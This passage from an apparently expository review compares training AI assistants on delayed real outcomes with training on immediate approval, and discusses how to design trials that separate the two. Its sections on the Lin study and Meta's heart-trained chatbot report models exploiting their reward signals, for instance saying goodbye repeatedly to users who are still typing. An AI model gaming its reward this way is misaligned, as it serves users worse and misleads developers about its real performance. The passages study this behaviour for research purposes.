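Practice with the role-playing user raised the assistant's simulated score by 20 points, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so a substantial benefit is unlikely. Practice with the more realistic simulator produced an assistant that people did prefer. But this simulator was also too optimistic as a test, because the assistant that had practised with the role-playing user scored 12 points higher on it than the untrained one, an improvement that people didn't notice. The AI judges may account for some of this overestimate.

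The 58.1% measures preference at the moment of reading, which hindsight feedback should improve on. Suh and colleagues show that more realistic simulated users can lead to better-liked assistants, but did not test whether the assistants' help turned out well for anyone.

*MIMESIS* (2026) combines a simulator trained on human conversations with a form of hindsight feedback that turns the simulated user's private thoughts and later replies into advice for the AI agent about what the user had needed. Even without this advice, agents that practised with the simulator did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 playing the user. This held for all nine user models reserved for testing, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned one simulator's quirks. But the test users were also models, and they may share faults. In Zhou and colleagues' study, general-purpose models from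 different companies tended to be too easy as simulated users, in similar ways.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) points out that researchers usually check simulators one reply or one feature of language at a time. A simulator can pass such a check and still get the mix of people wrong, for example if every message sounds human but none of the simulated shoppers ever looks up a model number.

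### What happens to the errors during training?

Work on AI research also provides the clearest evidence of how a model learns to exploit a predictor during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training other language models. They estimated that running every proposal would have cost over $16 million, so they had GPT-6-sol predict how much each one would help, starting from the records of 100 real experiments, and used the predictions as the reward.

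The researchers confirmed the gains by running the experiments on tasks they had kept out of training. On the conventional type of language model, the trained model's proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Before training, its proposals had increased the error by 0.008. GPT-6-sol's own proposals reduced it by about 0.006, so the trained model outperformed the model whose predictions were used to train it.

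These predictions needed regular correction. At intervals during training, Lin and colleagues ran some of the proposals that GPT-6-sol rated most highly and added the results to its records. They also trained a version whose records never changed. Early in that version's training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. With updated records, it picked the better proposal 61% of the time at the end of training.

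In one mistake, GPT-6-sol predicted that a change to Nanochat's optimiser would produce a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the researchers' scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. Without corrections, the share of Nanochat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%. With corrections, it fell to 8% after the first round of real experiments. The final improvement also depended on which proposals the researchers checked. When they used the same number of real runs on randomly chosen proposals, it was 0.011 instead of 0.017.

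A similar procedure for an AI assistant would be to give its most highly rated new answers to some real users, wait for the outcomes and use them to correct the world model. The main obstacle would be the wait. Lin and colleagues corrected their predictor three times in the standard version of the method. If each outcome took six months to appear, three corrections would take a year and a half.

Looking further ahead within a simulation can also matter. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business that an AI agent runs for 90 days. The agent buys fruit and vegetables every morning for walk-in shoppers and six restaurants or caterers. If it delivers too little, some customers order less for weeks. Emergency purchases to cover the shortage cost about two and a half times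 the wholesale price, and the agent may run out of cash.

At first, the researchers rewarded a model for single restocking decisions about onions. Its score on those decisions rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The score covered too short a period and too little of the business to measure how an order for onions affected everything else. Suppliers charge small-order fees that depend on all the products on the truck, unsold stock spoils over several days, and every purchase draws on the same cash.

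They then rewarded the final result. They took archived runs by stronger AI models on four businesses, picked a morning between day 60 and day 85, and recreated the business exactly as it stood then. The model being trained, Qwen3.8-27B, played the rest of the quarter four times from that point. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. The four attempts also had the same random events, so any differences between them came from the model's own decisions. The whole training took only 64 such attempts.

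The researchers kept a sixth business sealed for the final test and ran the model on it for 12 quarters before training and 12 after:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew protection from customers | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The gain in profit was $1,489 (standard error $1,133), with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about $700 to an increase of about $3,700. Severe losses fell from 25% of quarters to 8%, a difference of only two quarters. If the four quarters with severe losses had fallen at random among the 24, a split at least this uneven would occur 59% of the time. On the fifth business, which the researchers used for development, their declared rule for choosing between the models selected the untrained one.

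The change in behaviour is more convincing than the change in profit. The trained model kept its promises to customers more consistently, but it still held too little stock and so spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases. Bansal and colleagues conclude that noticing a delayed effect, acting on it and making money from it are separate achievements. An assistant could similarly learn to warn people about a bad purchase without learning to help them find a good one.

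SMB Bench doesn't estimate the benefit of hindsight over approval, because the comparison is with an untrained model. The sealed business was also part of the same simulation, so its results show whether the training carries over to a new simulated business, but results in a real one could differ.

### Learning from records

Using recorded outcomes avoids the problem of invented consequences. Suppose a shop has kept its assistant's past conversations and later asked the customers how their purchases turned out. It could train a new assistant on these outcomes and try to estimate how well that assistant would have done for the same customers. Researchers call this kind of estimation off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

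The usual method is importance weighting. Cases in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would often do count for more, and the other cases count for less:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it} \mid x_{it})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{it} \mid x_{it})}$$

For customer *i*, *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the outcome, *a*<sub>it</sub> is the action the old policy took at step *t*, and *x*<sub>it</sub> is the information it had. Each fraction compares how likely the new and old policies are to take that action. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the product of the fractions for all *T* steps.

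In an invented example, the old assistant recommended the $953 television to 900 customers and the $1,475 one to 100, choosing at random. The first group lost $300 each on average, and the second gained $100. A new assistant would recommend the $1,475 set 80% of the time. Customers who got that recommendation therefore receive a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the others receive 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The estimate for the new assistant is

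$$\frac{100 \times 8 \times \$100 + 900 \times 0.222 \times (-\$300)}{1{,}000} = \$20$$

This is correct on average, since 80% of $100 minus 20% of $300 is also $20. But the estimate now depends heavily on 100 people. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted cases would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is about 155, although the shop has 1,000 records. If the assistant made two such decisions independently for each customer, the effective sample size would be about 24, and with three decisions, about 4. The problem is much worse in long conversations, because the old assistant almost never wrote exactly what the new one would write. Researchers can group answers into broad types, such as "recommends the cheaper set", but then they must assume that the wording makes no difference.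 If the old assistant never took an action, its records contain no information about what that action leads to.

The other danger is confounding, which arises when something missing from the records affects both the action and the outcome. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients are mildly ill, of whom 10% will die, and 1,000 are severely ill, of whom 50% will die. Doctors give a low dose of a drug to 90% of the mild cases and a high dose to 90% of the severe ones, and the rest of each group get the other dose. The drug has no effect on anyone, yet mortality is 14% among patients on the low dose and 46% among those on the high dose. Comparing equally ill patients would show that the dose makes no difference, but that requires knowing how ill each patient was. An analysis of records that omit this will wrongly find that high doses kill people, and a million more such records won't correct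 the error.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers argued publicly about both problems after Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. When it causes dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. More than 40% of patients in this condition die in hospital, and according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, experts still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

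The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and for each block it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The reward depended on whether the patient survived, so the system was trained on real outcomes in hindsight.

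Komorowski and colleagues estimated from the records that the system's policy was better than the doctors'. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had happened to give the recommended doses. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* adds that outcomes got worse the further the doses were from the recommended ones.

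The example of the useless drug shows that the pattern in mortality can appear even when a system's advice has no effect on anyone. A system that recommends the low dose to everybody would appear to save lives, because mortality is 14% among patients whose treatment matched its advice and 46% among the others. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already warned that confounding can make such informal measures misleading. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality in the same way for a sepsis system that preceded the AI Clinician.

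Importance weighting is a better method, but sepsis treatment involves many decisions, one for each of the 18 four-hour blocks in three days. If a system recommends a single dose in each block, a patient who received a different dose even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose that doctors had an 80% chance of agreeing with the system in each block, independently of the others. About 308 of the 17,083 patients would then match its advice throughout. With a 50% chance, there would probably be none. In the records used by *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, so the records contain few examples of a policy that relies on them.

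In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments it would recommend to individual patients. This usefully complements an average, because a policy can have a high estimated value and still recommend something that a doctor at the bedside would consider dangerous. Komorowski and colleagues published a further paper that year, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, which described their methods in more detail. That detail can clear up misunderstandings, but it doesn't add data on patients who received treatments that doctors rarely gave.

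Despite their argument, the two sides agreed on some of the questions to ask about these systems. Komorowski and two of his co-authors helped Gottesman write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which advises readers to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample size was, and whether the system would behave as intended with future patients.

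*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* describes a later experiment that used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's advice affects what doctors prescribe. This matters because advice can't help patients if doctors ignore it. But an experiment using scenarios can't measure whether the advice saves lives. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients or hospitals to receive the advice or not, then compare deaths.

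Records of AI conversations can be more complete than hospital records. A doctor may choose a treatment partly because a patient looks sicker than their recorded measurements would indicate, and never write that down. An AI assistant's answer depends only on its inputs and on chance, and a developer can store both the inputs and the probability of each answer. A complete log therefore contains everything that influenced the choice of answer, apart from chance. The shop would still need outcomes from customers who don't reply to its questions, and the effective sample size would still shrink sharply in long conversations. Recorded outcomes are therefore most useful for evaluating small changes to an existing assistant, but training with hindsight feedback may change it a great deal.

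### What must a simulator predict?

A simulator should be judged by whether it can predict Δ, the difference in real outcomes between the hindsight-trained and approval-trained assistants. It can sound human and get the averages nearly right but still fail this test. Suppose that 60% of real shoppers buy a suitable television with the approval-trained assistant and 64% with the hindsight-trained one. A simulator that predicts 63% and 61% is off by only three points each time, but it ranks the assistants in the wrong order. One that predicts 75% and 79% does better on this test, because it gets the difference exactly right even though both predictions are 15 points too high.

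A single correct prediction could be luck, so researchers should test the simulator on many pairs of assistants. If its choices were random, it would pick the better assistant in at least 15 of 20 pairs about 2% of the time. Running 20 studies with people is expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, which is to compare systems broadly in simulation and then have people do a smaller set of tasks. The smaller set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks, and researchers should report whether the ranking stays the same.

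The real cases must also be new to the simulator, so a developer who has adjusted it to reproduce one group's behaviour needs to test it on a different group. The test should include conversations with the finished assistants, because Lin and colleagues' uncorrected predictor was quite accurate early in training but worse than chance by the end. If developers train the assistant further against the same simulator, they need to test the simulator again.

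A simulator's ability to predict rare disasters has to be tested separately. If an assistant's advice ruins one user in 200, a study of 100 people has about a 61% chance of including no such case, and a simulator that never predicts one would then appear correct. Researchers may have to look for these cases deliberately, for example by recruiting people with little money or unusual needs. Correctly predicting which televisions people keep also does not show that a simulator can predict who will regret a mortgage. Its predictions should count as evidence only for the kinds of people, decisions and time periods for which its past predictions have come true.

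## What comparison would isolate the effect of the feedback?

To isolate the effect of the feedback, researchers have to give each real user one of two assistants that differ only in their training feedback. The closest field test is Meta's 2024 trial of a tool for writing Facebook ads. Training on the results of past ads made the tool's suggestions more effective, but the trial doesn't show that hindsight was the reason.

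To isolate the effect of the feedback, a trial would need more comparison groups than just the approval-trained and hindsight-trained assistants. It would also need several training runs of each method, because adding users cannot make up for too few runs.

### Meta's advertising trial

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other versions of an ad that a business has written. The business can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a new model for the tool that was trained on the results of earlier ads.

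Before the tool existed, businesses were testing several human-written versions of the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers took versions with at least 2,000 views, paired them up and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. These comparisons weren't perfect experiments, because Meta's system favoured the versions that were doing well, but there were about 7 million of them. The researchers used them instead of human rankings to train a reward model. On new pairs, it picked the preferred version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used PPO to train the writing model to produce text that scored highly on the reward model.

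This is hindsight feedback for the business, since the reward depends on what happened when the ads ran rather than on how much anyone there liked the text. But a click is still the viewer's immediate reaction to the ad, so an ad that falsely promised a 3D television might well get more clicks than an honest one.

The trial ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or an older model. After adjusting for advertisers' earlier click rates and other characteristics, the click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296, 95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. A simple comparison of total clicks and views gives a 13% increase, from 3.04% with the older model to 3.44% with AdLlama, so the evidence that the click rate rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose. Advertisers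 with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

This is impressive for a live product, but the control doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight. The older model had learned only to imitate example ads. AdLlama started from that model and received further training by reinforcement learning on millions of additional ads. If Meta had given a copy of the older model the same amount of extra training, but based on people's opinions of the ads, it might have improved just as much. AdLlama's training also involved some human approval. Its text became repetitive or irrelevant when training went on too long, so the researchers used a small set of human preferences to help decide which version to keep.

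Clicks were also both the reward used in training and the outcome measured in the trial. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for the true goal, purchases, which are hard to measure because they are much rarer. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, a trial would need roughly 50 times as many views to detect the same percentage change in purchases. That explains why Meta counted clicks, but the trial doesn't show whether the businesses sold more.

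Two side effects also make the result harder to interpret. Businesses with AdLlama ran more versions of their ads, so Meta's delivery system had more to choose from, which may have raised the click rate even if the average version was no better. The advertisers were also competing for the same people's attention, so if somebody clicked on an AdLlama ad instead of a rival's, the difference between the groups grew without adding to the total number of clicks. The same could happen with an assistant that helps people apply for jobs, because an applicant who uses it may get a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

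### How close have other studies come?

Another Meta experiment had a much better control. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. The versions differed only in the weight given to Love reactions. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

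| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the largest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

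Users give hearts on the spot, so this experiment tests immediate approval rather than hindsight, and here too the main result was the same measure used as the reward. But the design is close to one that would test hindsight. A developer could repeat the experiment, training one version on hearts and another on what users report two weeks later, with both signals given the same weight.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict the measured shift in people's beliefs. The researchers compared models that used it with models that imitated earlier persuasive conversations and with models that had no persuasion training, but not with a matched model trained on approval. A change of belief is also not a benefit in itself, since people can be persuaded of something false.

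How much people approve of a reply may well differ from how much it persuades them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) raises the possibility that training a model on preferences between two replies doesn't directly make it more persuasive. But the study compared stages that build on each other, so a later stage differs from an earlier one in both the amount and the kind of training.

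A shopping experiment came closer to measuring what people do with their money. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a week-long test on a commercial search engine with more than 10 million users. Half the traffic went to a new system for arranging pages of results. Clicks rose by 0.14%, average purchases per user by 1.01% and the value of sales by 0.44%. The rise in purchases was about seven times the rise in clicks, so clicks were a poor guide to the size of the change in purchases. Sales figures would still count a purchase like the man's $953 television as a success, so they don't show whether buyers were glad of what they bought.

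Real outcomes are easier to collect in forecasting. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

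On 1,265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.190 (lower is better) with seven forecasts combined for each question. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the betting market scored 0.151. So training on real outcomes can improve a model's forecasts. The model's estimated betting earnings came from simulated bets, and the study did not include an otherwise identical model trained on approval.

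Training on the outcomes of advice is harder than training on the outcomes of forecasts. An election has the same result whatever the model predicted, so one result is enough to score every possible forecast. But when an assistant recommends a television, the shop learns how that purchase turned out, not what would have happened after different advice. Forecasting does show that developers can train on delayed outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's predictions, collects the results after the events happen and then updates the model, on a daily cycle.

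These studies include most elements of a good test, but none randomly assigned real users to assistants that differed only in whether they were trained on approval or hindsight feedback.

### Designing the comparison

The simplest way to keep the prompts and answers the same is to have raters judge the same conversations with different information. Suppose a shop records 20,000 conversations with its current assistant and asks the customers a month later how their purchases turned out. Hired raters then judge the conversations, and chance decides what else each rater sees:

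| Group | What the raters see besides the conversation |
|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing |
| Informed approval | The product's specifications |
| Hindsight | The customer's report |
| Informed hindsight | The specifications and the customer's report |
| Shuffled hindsight | A different customer's report |

The developer trains a copy of the assistant on each set of ratings and randomly assigns new customers to the copies. If a customer never sent a report, the developer must exclude that customer's conversation from every set. Otherwise the approval-trained copy would learn from more conversations and a different mix of customers.

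Comparing informed hindsight with informed approval tests whether hindsight improves the assistant more than a fact-check does. Both groups of raters know that the $953 television can't play 3D films, but only those with the report know that a different customer's set was too big for his living room and that he returned it. If the two assistants serve customers equally well, the developer can give raters a specification sheet and skip the month's wait.

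The shuffled group tests whether hindsight merely makes an assistant cautious. Its raters read about just as many disappointing purchases, but the reports come from customers other than the one the assistant advised. They will mark down a true claim about 3D as often as a false one, so the assistant can't learn from the reports which claims are true. It can still learn to hedge, or to talk people out of buying, because a vague answer is harder to contradict. If real customers do as well with this assistant as with the hindsight-trained one, the benefit didn't come from matching each answer to its own consequences. The researchers should swap reports only between customers who bought the same kind of product, since raters would notice a mismatch.

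Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, included a similar control. They had two small models make pairs of forecasts on 9,427 questions, ranked each pair by which forecast was closer to the real result, and trained the models on the rankings with DPO. Control copies got the same forecasts with the rankings randomised. These are the average Brier scores on 2,300 later questions:

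| Model | Original | Random rankings | True rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

For Phi-4, a third of the apparent improvement (0.007 out of 0.021) also appeared when the rankings were random. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 picked up information from the news articles in the training material, because its own knowledge ended earlier. Without the control, they would have attributed the whole improvement to the outcomes. Random rankings made no difference for DeepSeek-R1, so how much the control mattered would have been hard to predict.

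Randomising the final rankings destroys all the information in them, whereas a rater in the shop's shuffled group, who reads the wrong customer's report, can still react to the conversation. Random rankings are a better control for extra training of any kind than the shop's version, but a worse one for caution.

One more group of customers should get the original assistant, which needs no further training. In Liang and colleagues' truthfulness tests, much of the gap arose because approval-based training made the model worse. A developer who finds the same thing in the field might do best to skip this stage of training.

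Hypothetical results show how much the extra groups can change the conclusion. Suppose customers lose an average of $60 each with the approval-trained assistant and $35 with the shuffled one, but gain $10 with informed approval and $15 with informed hindsight. In a trial of only the approval-trained and informed-hindsight assistants, hindsight would appear to be worth $75 per customer. But $70 of that would be available from a specification sheet, and only $5 would depend on knowing the consequences.

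An assistant may learn less from each hindsight rating than from each immediate one, because outcomes depend partly on luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can turn out right and a well-supported forecast can turn out wrong. Likewise, a customer may blame good advice for a television that arrived broken. Learning less from each rating is a real drawback of hindsight, so a comparison with equal numbers of ratings should not adjust for it. Hindsight ratings also cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget should instead compare assistants whose ratings cost the same in total.

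The hindsight and approval experiments must also use the same version of the optimisation algorithm. Turtel and colleagues found that a small difference in the algorithm greatly changed how extreme their model's forecasts were, even though the reward was still the Brier score. When the algorithm divided each question's rewards by their spread, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without that step. If only one of the experiments included the step, readers could easily mistake the resulting overconfidence for an effect of the feedback.

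Identical settings can still have unequal effects, because the same penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains an assistant less when its reward model gives more widely spread scores. Researchers can train each kind of assistant at several strengths, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, and compare assistants that have drifted equally far. Otherwise one method might look safer than the other only because it was applied more weakly.

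### How many users does it take?

The number of users depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation between people. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of that difference is √(2/*n*). The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 to reach it four times out of five. Therefore

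$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Liang and colleagues' study with people found a *d* of about 0.79, which by this formula requires 25 independent participants per group. Effects on real outcomes are likely to be much smaller, because people check claims, ignore advice and have bad luck that no assistant could prevent. At *d* = 0.1, a trial needs 1,570 people per group.

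Because *d* is squared, the most interesting comparison can require by far the most customers. Suppose that individual outcomes in the invented shop have a standard deviation of $250. The $75 difference is then 0.3 standard deviations, which takes 175 customers per group to detect. The $5 difference that depends on knowing the consequences is only 0.02 standard deviations, which takes about 39,000 per group. In a smaller trial, informed hindsight and informed approval would probably not differ significantly, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that they were equally good. They should report the range of differences consistent with the data, so that a developer can decide whether $5 would be worth a month's wait.

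People who ignore the assistant still count towards the group assigned to it, which reduces the average effect. If half of the customers ignore it, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

Detecting rare disasters also requires large trials. If one assistant ruins one user in 200 and the other ruins one in 400, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 9,400 people per group. A trial big enough to measure the average benefit could easily miss this difference.

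Researchers can reduce these numbers by using what they know about each person before the trial begins. If that information predicts a share *R*² of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs only 1 − *R*² times as many people. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had a small language model make such predictions for trials including one that tested whether making scientific papers free to read led to more citations. The model read pairs of abstracts and judged, among other things, which paper would be cited more. In one setting, adjusting for its judgements improved precision about as much as adding nearly 50% more papers. With a gain of that size, a trial that needed 1,570 people per group would need about 1,050.

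Inaccurate predictions don't bias the estimate if researchers use them properly. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves this for its own method, which corrects the predictions and gives more weight to those that track the real outcomes. In a trial of shopping assistants, a model could predict each customer's outcome from their opening message. The prediction must not use the rest of the conversation, because the assistant has already influenced it.

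Another way to need fewer participants is to have everyone try every model. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people each talked to four models, including an untuned one and one trained on many people's pooled preferences, then rated and ranked them. Each person serves as their own control, so differences between generous and harsh raters cancel out. If a person's outcomes with two assistants are correlated at 0.5, a study can detect *d* = 0.1 with 785 people in total instead of 3,140. This works well for ratings but badly for lasting consequences, because someone who has just bought a television with one assistant's help doesn't need to buy another with a second assistant's help.

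### When participants are not independent

The formula for *n* assumes that each person supplies independent evidence. In Liang and colleagues' study, each batch of ten people had the same scenario, assistant and prewritten replies. If one of those replies contained a false claim about 8K resolution, it could mislead all ten, so asking them about it provides less information than asking ten people about ten different replies.

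The usual correction is the design effect, which shows how much the shared circumstances inflate the variance:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of people in each batch and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0, the outcomes are independent, and if ρ is 1, all ten people have the same outcome, so the batch gives only as much information as one person.

Liang and colleagues found average utilities of 0.43 and −0.16, with standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.87. Treating all 200 people as independent gives

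$$t = \frac{0.43-(-0.16)}{\sqrt{0.60^2/100 + 0.87^2/100}} \approx 5.6$$

The published averages don't include the correlation within batches, so suppose it was 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, each group of 100 gives about as much information as 36 independent people, and *t* falls to 5.6/√2.8, or about 3.3. That is still good evidence of a difference, but much weaker. Both groups had the same ten scenarios, so the effect of a scenario being easy or hard would mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. The 0.2 should therefore include only correlation from effects that don't cancel, such as a misleading reply from one assistant.

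Adding participants would not have solved this. With ten scenarios and a correlation of 0.2, even a million people per group would provide only as much information as 50 independent participants. The same 100 people spread over 100 scenarios, with one person in each, would have had a design effect of 1. For a fixed number of participants, using many scenarios with a few people in each is therefore better.

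Large field trials can have the same problem. Meta randomly assigned users to its heart-trained chatbots, but Han and colleagues calculated their p-values as if each of the million prompts per version were independent. Someone who likes giving hearts may give several, and all of that person's prompts go to the same version. The 9.7% increase was barely significant (p = 0.034), and a design effect of 1.17 would make it nonsignificant. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of only 0.02 between outcomes for the same user would produce that design effect. The 28% increase would remain significant with any design effect up to about 9.

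The remedy is to analyse the data in the units that were randomly assigned. The researchers could calculate one heart rate for each user and compare the users. Jiang and colleagues similarly assigned whole advertisers and analysed each advertiser's total clicks and views.

### Why one training run is not enough

If a developer trains one assistant on hindsight and one on approval, the trial has a sample size of one for each training method, even with a million users, because everyone in a group uses the same assistant. Chance affects training at many points, such as the order of the examples and the answers the model happens to generate. One run may produce a helpful habit that another run of the same method does not.

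Suppose that each user's outcome is the sum of the method's average effect, a lucky or unlucky deviation for that training run, and individual variation. Let τ be the standard deviation between runs and σ the standard deviation between users. With *k* runs of each method and *n* users per method divided equally among them, the standard error of the estimated difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

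More users shrink the second term but do nothing to the first. If τ is 0.1 and there is one run of each method, the standard error can never fall below √(2 × 0.1²), or about 0.14. These are the standard errors when σ is 1:

| Runs per method | 1,570 users per method | 10,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.035 |

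To detect a difference of 0.1 with 80% power, the standard error must be below about 0.036. With one run of each method, even a million users are far too few. Sixteen runs with a million users are just enough, and so are 20 runs with 10,000 users. Adding runs doesn't require more users, because the researchers can divide the same users among the assistants.

The value of 0.1 for τ is an assumption, and the real figure could be much smaller or larger. A trial with one run of each method can't estimate τ, because its data can't distinguish a good method from a lucky run. Even a very small p-value would only show that these two particular assistants differ.

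Sometimes a developer only needs to know which model performs better. Meta had to choose between AdLlama and the older model, and its trial was a sensible way to do so. But that comparison doesn't by itself justify crediting the method with the difference between the two models.

Large effects are less vulnerable. If τ was 0.1 points of utility in Liang and colleagues' experiment, accounting for it as well as the clustering would reduce *t* from about 3.3 to 2.6. Hindsight also did better in simulation with their other pairs of assistants. A lucky run therefore probably doesn't explain the direction of the result, though only one pair was tested with real people. The heart experiment is also somewhat less vulnerable, because the number of hearts rose with the weight placed on them. However, if the weight had no effect, the three models would still fall in that order one time in six.

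A repetition should begin as early in the process as the claim requires. Rerunning only the last step, with the same ratings and the same reward model, doesn't show how much the result depends on which ratings the researchers happened to collect. If the claim is about hindsight feedback in general, they should draw a new sample of conversations and train a new reward model for each run. They also have to keep every run in the analysis, because a developer who trains five hindsight assistants and tests only the best one is partly measuring the benefit of having five attempts.

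The amount of computing needed depends on the size of the model. A university laboratory could manage 32 runs with an assistant as small as Liang and colleagues'. Han and colleagues used 256 powerful graphics processors for one to two days per run, so 32 runs would occupy all of them for one to two months. A reasonable compromise is to get a rough estimate of τ by repeating the training many times with a small model and simulated users, and then use it to decide how many runs the field trial needs. τ may be different with large models and real people, so the field trial should still include at least a few runs of each method.

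## How long must people be followed, and can early signs replace the wait?

Participants in Liang and colleagues' study learned within minutes whether their television met the requirement, but someone who leaves a job on an assistant's advice may need a year to find out whether it was a mistake. Researchers therefore have to follow people until the slowest serious harm would have appeared. An early sign can shorten the wait if it has correctly predicted the later outcome in long trials of similar changes, but it can stop predicting that outcome when an assistant is trained in a new way.

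### What follow-up has found about AI advice

Several recent trials measured how people were doing both immediately and days or weeks later, and they show what a study can miss by stopping early. None of them trained a model on hindsight feedback, so they don't estimate Δ.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

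They were no better off for it. Straight after the conversation, their well-being had fallen by 0.09 points relative to the comparison group on a combined scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points (interval 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). First-day results alone would have suggested that discussing problems with GPT-4o makes people feel worse than chatting about hobbies does, but the difference soon faded. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Three weeks is also too short to show whether a career change worked out.

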